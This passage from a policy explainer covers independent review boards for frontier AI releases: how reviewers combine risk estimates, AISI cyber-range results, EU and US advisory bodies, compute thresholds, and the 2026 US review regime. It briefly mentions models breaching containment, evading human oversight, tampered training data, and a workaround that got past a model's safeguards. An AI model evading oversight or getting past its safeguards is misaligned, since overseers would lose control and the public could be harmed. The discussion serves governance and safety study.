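Every row uses the same evidence and the same reviewers' opinions. The median protects the board from a member who is careless or wants to force a result, because it would still be 2% even if the highest estimate rose to 100%. But the median also gives no extra weight to the possibility that this member has noticed something the others missed, while the mean does, and sometimes gives it too much. If the fifth reviewer had said 14%, the mean would have been 4.8% and Petrel would have passed.

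If the board thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct way to combine their estimates. The mean also seems the better default for a rare but severe harm, since ignoring a justified alarm could do far more harm than delaying a release. The board should choose its rule before anyone gives an estimate, so that members can't pick a formula to get the verdict they want.

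The 5% limit needs a justification too. Ziosi and colleagues have the risk criteria chosen before anybody analyses the risk. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives of a safety case, and that reviewers should examine any objectives the developer chose. Other industries often use three bands instead of a single limit. In the middle band, between acceptable and unacceptable risk, the developer must take every reasonable measure to reduce it. If both 2% and 6% fell in that band, the board could stop arguing about averages and ask Halyard for better safeguards.

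It would also help to find out why one reviewer is much more worried than the rest. In structured elicitation, each expert first makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons, so that a senior or talkative member cannot sway the others. The group then compares the estimates and discusses the differences. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, which does not have to match the others, and the board combines these estimates by the rule it chose earlier.

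On Petrel's board, the fifth reviewer explains that a similar filter at another company missed dangerous requests when users split them across several conversations. Nobody else had considered this. The second estimates are 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 12%, with a median of 6% and a mean of 7%, so Petrel now fails under either. The estimates could have fallen instead if somebody had known that Halyard's filter reads a user's whole history. In both cases, the board could then test whether the filter catches split requests.

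There is reasonable evidence that such methods improve accuracy. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies of Delphi, the best-known method, in which people revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two, but they did not consistently beat other structured methods. Many of these experiments gave students questions with known answers, whereas no one knows the true chance that someone will misuse Petrel. Buhl and colleagues listed expert elicitation among the ways to justify thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but considered these techniques relatively early-stage.

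### How quickly a finding can expire

AISI's cyber tests in 2026 show how quickly a board's evidence may go out of date. The institute uses ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

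*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A board reassured by the earlier Cooling Tower result would no longer have had that reassurance, even though the model's name had not changed.

AISI spent five months preparing a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold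 for a lot longer".

These results have limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance. The range again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22% on this range. (The shortcut 3/n gives 25% because it is less accurate for small samples.) Despite these limits, by December a board needed a safety case that assumed a model might break into a hardened network, whereas in April it could still have treated this as an open question.

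The pace of change in AI makes it hard for a board to choose when an approval should expire. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, its estimate had been eight months. Over a year, tasks would grow almost three times longer at the slower rate and almost six times longer at the faster one. An approved model does not improve at that rate by itself, but a board's comparison of it with the rest of the market could soon be out of date.

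Buhl and colleagues recommend updating a safety case at regular intervals, after particular events, or both. In their sample case, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools and must prepare a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. For Petrel, a sensible list of triggers might look like this:

| Event | Why the board should look again |
|---|---|
| Halyard adds tools or further training | The board assessed a less capable product |
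| Somebody finds a jailbreak that works | The filter has a weakness that the 300 attacks missed |
| Halyard lets other companies build on Petrel | It may no longer be able to see or ban the users |
| The filter blocks fewer dangerous requests in real use than in tests | The tests did not resemble real use |
| Testers get much higher scores with more computing power | The original tests underestimated the model |
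| Six months pass | Small changes may have added up |

A full review after every event would take up most of the board's time, and Halyard might skip useful security updates to avoid a review. With a safety case, the board can see which claims depend on the evidence that changed and review only those. A new jailbreak, for example, would reopen the claim about the filter but not the one about theft. Halyard would learn of most of these events before the board did, so the mandate should also set a deadline for reporting them.

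A new review is of little use if nobody can act on it. Halyard can restrict Petrel while the model stays on Halyard's servers, but it could not recall the weights after publishing them. Before allowing publication, the board would have to consider what people might do with Petrel years later, using tools that don't exist when it decides.

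## How are outside boards staffed, and what powers do they have?

Petrel's board had the power to block a release. Few government boards of experts can block anything, because they usually advise an official who makes the decision. Their influence depends on who appoints them, what evidence they can get, whether the public sees their findings and how easily a government can dismiss them.

Three government boards differ greatly in their staffing and powers. The European Union's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the EU's AI law. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has examined nuclear reactors since the 1950s, and the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious hacks from 2022 until January 2025. Only the EU panel specialises in AI, but it is the newest, so most of the evidence about what happens to a board's advice comes from the American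 boards.

| | EU scientific panel | Reactor safeguards committee | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act | An act of Congress | A president's executive order |
| Who chooses members | The European Commission | The heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal agencies and the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Size and term | Up to 60, for two years, renewable | Up to 15, for four years | 15 at its launch, with a new choice of chair and deputy every two years |
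| Pay | Only for tasks that the AI Office requests | For each day of work | Industry members kept their main jobs |
| Ties to industry | No current job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Federal conflict-of-interest law applies | Industry experts held seats and recused themselves from some cases |
| Access to evidence | Asks the AI Office to obtain it | Reviews the licence application | Asked for it, with no subpoena power |
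| Effect of findings | The AI Office must consider an alert but may close it | The regulator must receive a report but need not follow it | Recommendations only |
| Who can abolish it | EU legislators | Congress | The president |

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the panel's first 60 members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That is the most it can appoint under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), its rulebook for the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Based on the nationalities the Commission lists, 11 members come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who resigned from Axon's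 board. Most of the panel's members work in universities.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that meet these conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

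An alert needs votes from a majority of the members (31 of 60). Members can start preparing one at any time, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include requesting documents and testing the model. It can also close the alert. The rules require the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. Alerts also aren't on the list of documents that officials must publish, so the public might never hear about an alert or its closure.

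The panel can demand evidence from a developer only through the Commission. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, first needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two people, may read the reply.

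This procedure protects trade secrets, but it would work badly in a case like Petrel's. Petrel's board found the 60 refusals by asking a simple follow-up question. Under the EU procedure, a rapporteur would have to justify a request for the logs before anyone knew they contained anything unusual. If the panel later voted for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members in favour would not have read the logs.

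So far the panel has mostly helped the AI Office improve the questions it asks developers. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the case affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

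The Commission's report mentions no qualified alert, but this is little evidence of whether the panel is willing to issue one, since it was still deciding the scope of its first projects at its meeting on 23 November. The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have already carried more weight than most advice, because the Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act.

### A reactor committee with a place in the law

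The Atomic Energy Act requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear reactor. The committee sends a report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes it unless it contains classified information. The NRC cannot lawfully skip the review, so the committee can delay a decision, but the NRC can still license a reactor that the committee has criticised.

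Congress gave the committee this position because regulators had overridden one of its warnings. In 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit could operate without danger to the public. Commissioner Thomas Murray told members of Congress about the committee's doubts. The commission approved construction anyway and declined to publish the committee's letter. The following year, Congress wrote the committee into law and made its reports public.

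Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was injured. The committee had not predicted that fault, but it had objected that the evidence could not support the claim that the reactor was safe. That is also likely to be the most common objection from reviewers of AI safety cases.

According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is now independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open, and any member of the public can ask to speak. An engineer who disagrees with the committee can see its reasoning and respond before the NRC decides.

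In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. He could not abolish the committee, but he could remove anything Congress had not specifically required. Its licensing reviews were to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). The order also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that implements the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter article for investors, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The law requires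 a review of new reactors, but the requirement to review renewals came from the NRC's own regulations, which the NRC can change.

A good argument for the change is that fifteen part-time experts cannot study everything closely, and their time is better spent on a new type of reactor than on the renewal of a familiar one. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. The banks in Hadley's study did something similar when they approved low-risk models almost instantly.

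The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as novel before the experts see the application. If NRC staff decide this under an 18-month deadline, they have a reason to call the application routine. An old reactor can also develop a new problem because of its age. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to describe the expert committee's role in the 27 sets of rule changes that followed the order.

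A board for AI would face the same difficulty whenever a developer described a model as a minor update. One solution would be to let the board choose some of its own cases, including a few that the developer and the regulator both consider routine, so that it could check whether they were right.

### Industry experts on a government board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021, and it began work the following year. Its members were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from private companies. The government included company experts because it wanted people who defended large networks, and most of them worked in industry. Robert Silvers of the Department of Homeland Security chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair.

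The board's best-known investigation concerned Microsoft. In 2023, hackers whom the board linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

Adkins recused herself from the case, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, served as acting deputy chair. Google competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing, so a Google executive could have benefited from a harsh report, whereas people usually worry that an industry reviewer will be too lenient. She could also have learned confidential details about a competitor.

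Recusal would be harder to arrange for frontier AI. Suppose five developers each hold a seat on a board that is reviewing a model from one of them. If only that developer's member withdraws, its four competitors remain. If all five withdraw, the board loses the people who know most about building such models. The competitors' experts could answer technical questions and leave before the board discusses its verdict, but they would still have seen the questions.

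The board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can subpoena both. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the cyber board limited subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated with the investigation anyway, and the board collected evidence from 20 organisations and experts, including victims of the attack and other technology companies, so it could compare their accounts with Microsoft's. A board that depended on one developer for all its evidence would have a much greater need for subpoena power.

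The board's report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 nonbinding recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The dismissals covered every committee, so they are not evidence that the government objected to the board's findings. But a memo was enough to stop the investigation because no statute established the board. When the president wanted a smaller reactor committee, by contrast, he had to leave it the duties that Congress had set in law.

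### From advice to veto

Boards can have several degrees of power between giving advice and making the decision:

| Power | If the board objects to Petrel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Halyard's chief executive reads the objection and may ignore it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Public advice | Customers, journalists and legislators can read it too | Cyber Safety Review Board |
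| Formal warning | An official must consider the objection by a deadline | EU scientific panel |
| Required review | Halyard must wait for the board's report, but an official can then approve the release | Reactor safeguards committee |
| Veto | Halyard cannot release Petrel unless the board changes its mind or loses an appeal | Petrel's board |

These powers don't always get stronger from top to bottom. A public report that frightens a company's customers can have more effect than a formal warning that an official closes after two weeks. A required review can also act as a veto if it takes long enough. A delay of a few months matters little for a reactor that will run for decades, but it could leave an AI model out of date. A required review for AI would therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the board misses it.

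Members of a board with veto power may become too cautious, because everyone can see the mistake if a model they approved causes harm, but few people notice the benefits of a model they wrongly blocked. A board that only advises can be more frank, because someone else has to weigh its concerns against other considerations, but its members may be less careful for the same reason.

Governments also have to choose whether to publish a board's findings. Publishing them puts pressure on the decision-maker and lets other experts correct the board's mistakes. But a full account of how testers got around Petrel's safeguards would help the next attacker. The reactor committee publishes by default and withholds only what is classified, which is a sensible compromise. The EU panel's opinions are also public by default, except for trade secrets, confidential business information and matters of strategic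 interest to the EU. Those exceptions are broad enough to cover most of the interesting facts about a frontier model.

An AI review board that could compel a developer to hand over its logs but had no say over the release might achieve more than a board that could veto the release but had no access to evidence. The first board could publish information that nobody outside the company had.

### When did advice change anything?

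Advisory boards can have influence even though the people they advise can ignore them. The best evidence is Microsoft's response to the cyber board. In September 2023, the company published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. In November, it told the board that the explanation was inaccurate but left it online. It corrected the explanation in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The board got this correction without a subpoena and before publishing its findings.

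After the report came out, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

The board was only one of several influences on these changes. Microsoft had started a security programme in November 2023, and Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email by January 2024. Microsoft also sells a great deal of software to the US government, which gave it a strong reason to take an official report seriously. The correction is stronger evidence of the board's influence than the pay rule, because Microsoft had known for months that its explanation was wrong and changed it only when the board questioned it.

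The 1956 reactor letter shows how the same kind of advice can fail. The experts had identified a serious gap in the evidence, but their only official audience was a commission that wanted to build reactors. Once the dispute reached Congress, their advice influenced the law, but too late to change the decision on that reactor. Advice seems to work best when it is public and specific, and when someone with power over the decision-maker reads it. In Microsoft's case, a large customer and a congressional committee had that power.

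A frontier developer might be harder to influence. If its customers care mainly about how capable a model is, a critical report about the model's hacking skills could even make it more appealing to them. The developer might also have released the model before the report came out. The cyber board reviewed incidents after they happened, when the damage was clear and spending a few months on a report delayed nothing. A board that reviews a model before release has to convince people of harm that has not occurred.

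Boards can lose influence even when their advice is good. Drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine that their advisers voted against. One modest protection would be to require officials who reject a board's advice to publish their reasons. The EU could add this requirement to the rules on qualified alerts without giving the panel a veto.

### A board that oversees the auditors

A board can also influence reviews without judging any model itself. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to set the standards for AI audits. Auditors would examine the developers, regulators would decide what the law requires, and the board would determine what a proper audit has to include. Similarly, in accounting, a company's auditors check its accounts against standards that the company did not write.

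One argument for a permanent board, rather than a single published standard, is that AI changes too quickly. Within about a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images. A standard for auditing the original chatbot would not have covered the risks of the later product. A permanent board would keep revising its standards and could declare old ones obsolete, which nobody can do at present.

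Manheim and colleagues want audits to cover how a company develops a model as well as the finished product, because problems such as tampered training data can leave no visible trace in the final model. An auditor might examine versions of the model during training, how the company is managed, and how it monitors the model after release. The auditor could also ask developers to predict a model's abilities before training it, then compare the predictions with the results. A model that turned out much more capable than its developer expected would be a warning sign even if it passed its tests.

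Manheim and colleagues propose a rule about repairs that is stricter than many developers would like. If an auditor found a way around Petrel's filter and Halyard fixed it before the release, the audit report would still have to describe the failure. Otherwise a company could use the auditor as a free testing service, fix each problem quietly and publish a clean result. They also think auditors should be suspicious if a company has no record of finding problems itself.

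This rule could give developers a reason to show the auditor less, because every discovery would appear in a public report. The board could reduce this problem by judging a company less harshly for failures it disclosed than for failures it concealed. That would fit the approach of Manheim and colleagues, who see an audit mainly as a way to establish facts. By that standard, an audit that found a model can help with hacking would be a success, even though the finding is bad news about the model.

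The proposal lets developers help set the standards, because companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Under the proposal, evaluators may need to work inside a company and sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public so that readers could tell what an auditor was not free to say. Publishing the agreements is useful and inexpensive, and any existing board could do it.

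It is harder to see how the standards board would stay independent. Manheim and colleagues criticise industry-led standards for lacking credibility and worry that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers, could let the industry control the rules. But the board they propose also needs the industry's active support. Whether developers came to control it would depend on how many votes they had and who funded it. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, gives some of its board seats to the industry.

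A standards board also has no direct power over a release. Even if a well-conducted audit revealed a serious danger, Halyard could sell Petrel the next day unless a regulator or a review board acted on the result. The standards board would make the evidence more reliable for whoever decides on the release.

### Who is left to serve?

All of these boards need people who understand frontier AI and have no stake in the verdict, and there may not be many. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, said in its comments on the EU's draft rules that advanced expertise on AI risks is scarce worldwide. It therefore welcomed the decision to let non-Europeans join the panel. Much of the knowledge about training a frontier model also comes from doing it, which only a few companies can afford.

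Members of the EU's scientific panel cannot work for an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission asked applicants to declare jobs, consultancy, research funding and advisory roles from the previous five years, along with relevant interests of their parents, children and spouses. The Commission publishes the declarations.

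A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would have excluded some of the panel's most relevant members, including Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know which documents exist and which questions official answers leave out. They may also have old friends at the company, a grievance against it or shares in it. The declaration form covers current investments because a shareholder has a stake in the outcome no matter when they left the company.

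Working for an evaluator also ties a member to developers, though less obviously, because evaluators depend on developers for access. Marius Hobbhahn, another member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, whose tests appear in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The EU's declaration form covers support for a member's research organisation, so the Commission can exclude a member from a particular case. This seems better than excluding evaluators altogether, since they have more practice than almost anyone at testing models they did not build.

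A board could also require a waiting period, such as two years out of the industry before joining. Members would have weaker loyalties to former employers, but their knowledge would be two years out of date. Outdated knowledge would be less of a problem for someone who examines a company's management than for someone who examines its latest training methods. A board could set a longer waiting period for voting members than for the specialists who advise them.

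Pay affects who can afford to serve. The EU pays panel members who lead or contribute to a task, but only if the AI Office requested it. A member who spent three weeks preparing an alert on the panel's own initiative would apparently receive only travel expenses. So the panel is least likely to have time for its most independent work. A small budget that the panel controlled would fix this.

Part-time pay also favours people with another secure income, such as professors, and most of the EU panel works in universities. Academics may have fewer conflicts of interest than industry experts, but they have teaching and research commitments. An urgent review of a frontier model could need several weeks of full-time work at short notice. The reactor committee's daily pay suits such reviews better, because members who work more earn more.

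Governments can buy some of the missing expertise. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the European Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, which tests AI models, to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. Contractors can do the long technical work while a part-time board questions the results. But contractors and boards draw on the same small group of experts, so board members may review work by their colleagues, former colleagues or future employers.

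The EU panel's rules set no waiting period for members who want to join a developer after their term. A member who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, and a declaration of past interests would not reveal that. Banning such moves would make a two-year, part-time appointment much less attractive, particularly to younger researchers. A fairer ban might cover only developers whose models the member had personally reviewed, and pay the member during the waiting period.

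## Which developers must submit to review, and who decides?

Most laws and proposals focus on the companies that develop the most capable models, because reviewing every chatbot would be expensive and reveal little. They identify these companies by how much computation they used to train a model, how much money they make or spend, or what the model can do in tests.

### Three ways to draw the line

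Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a standard language model, a common estimate is the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, times six. Suppose that Wick, an invented start-up, trains a model with 250 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

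This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also proposes 10²⁶.

Wick has 20 employees and $8 million in annual revenue, and its model can break into well-defended computer networks. Corbel, an invented supermarket chain with revenue of $30 billion, used 10²⁴ operations to train a model that answers customers' questions and is useless for hacking.

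| Test | Wick | Corbel |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Not covered |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Advanced hacking ability in tests | Covered | Not covered |

Developers can count computation before training starts, so everybody knows early whether a review will be necessary. But Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that more efficient methods may eventually let developers match today's frontier models with less computation. The group wants the regulator to adjust the threshold on a fixed schedule and later replace it with a definition based on capabilities. A count of training operations also leaves out the tools and computing power that a model gets after training.

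Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares small companies compliance costs. But it measures a company's ability to pay for a review better than the need for one. On its own, it would cover Corbel's harmless chatbot and miss Wick. A spending test would at least cover a rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet. The blueprint would apply to developers that have reached 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so it would still miss Wick.

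A capability test comes closest to measuring what a board wants to know, but somebody has to run it before anyone knows whether the model needs a review. It also covers only the abilities that the testers chose. The American government's test, for example, covers hacking, so Halyard's model Petrel, whose main danger was its knowledge of viruses, would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking.

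It seems sensible to use computation as a first screen and let an authority add models that fall below it. The EU does this. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An authority with this power would be likely to catch Wick's model, provided that somebody outside the company knew about it.

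### Voluntary review in the United States

No federal law requires developers to submit a model for review before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. The order also required them to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

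Under the executive order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps them choose. The public may have to wait longer, because the 30 days end when these partners get the model. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

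Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued Anthropic a compulsory export control directive. On 9 June, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

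The two sides disagree about whether this was justified. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave users Mythos 5's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

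Anthropic then tested other models on the same task. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight models tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If this is right, the demonstration was a poor reason to single out Fable 5, although the same trick might still unlock something worse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. An independent board could have repeated the comparison in a few days and published the results.

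On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for their research.

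OpenAI had meanwhile shown GPT-5.6 to the government and hoped to release it widely. At the administration's request, it first released the model on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stage the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It objected to making this the normal process but complied because it thought that was the best way to a wider release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after talks in which it made many changes, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026).

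### Is this a licence?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in Lawfare, describes the American arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his longer version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now sets the standards for a new model, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. Conner thinks these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. Conner also argues that OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

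The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of early users. According to the same article, however, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ..." and that companies take part voluntarily.

The government has a good case based on the text of the order, which neither requires developers to submit models nor penalises those who decline. But Conner's description better fits the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted a wide launch, officials asked it to wait, and the launch followed what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light" from the administration. It is less clear that every frontier developer needs such permission, because OpenAI agreed to wait and nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused.

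The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before sharing either model with a foreign national, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. A normal licensing system might suit developers better than the current one, since they would know the criteria and how long a decision should take.

Critics of the restrictions include Trump's own former AI adviser, David Sacks. He warned that limiting access to the best American models would undermine the president's strategy of winning an AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, objected more to the lack of preparation, calling the approval system "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

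### Rules that most developers have not read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the administration showed the current draft to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's finding that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Both accounts could be true if the government invited a few small companies and left out most others.

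In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI testing framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

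Critics say that this secrecy favours large companies. Suppose Halyard has read the framework and Wick has not. Halyard can run similar tests in advance, fix problems early and set a realistic launch date. Wick doesn't know whether its model is covered and may find out only when an official calls. A month's delay would also hurt Wick more, because it has one product and limited savings. An investor might reasonably prefer Halyard even if Wick had the safer model.

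There are good reasons to keep part of the system secret. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and detailed results might help attackers. But these reasons apply much less to the definition of a covered model, the timetable or the name of the person who decides. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but not for a secret framework.

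The government also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get to use powerful models before their competitors do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that a federal standards agency publish criteria. It also criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have the necessary security clearances and don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

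### Open-weight and foreign developers

Some of the developers missing from the August meeting are also the hardest to review, because they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Petrel's board could require Halyard to keep its model on its own servers, but that condition would make no sense for a company that plans to give its model away. Any review of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before publication. Export controls can still help after that, but only at the right points in the supply chain, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

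American law makes such a review harder. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission before somebody speaks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but still wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A clear law from Congress would probably be easier to defend than another executive order.

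A foreign developer can ignore a request from the US government. The government's leverage comes from things the developer wants, such as customers, advanced chips or access to cloud computing. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, so the European Commission can threaten its access to a large market. That threat works well against a company that sells subscriptions, but less well against one that posts free weights on a foreign website and has no European customers to lose.

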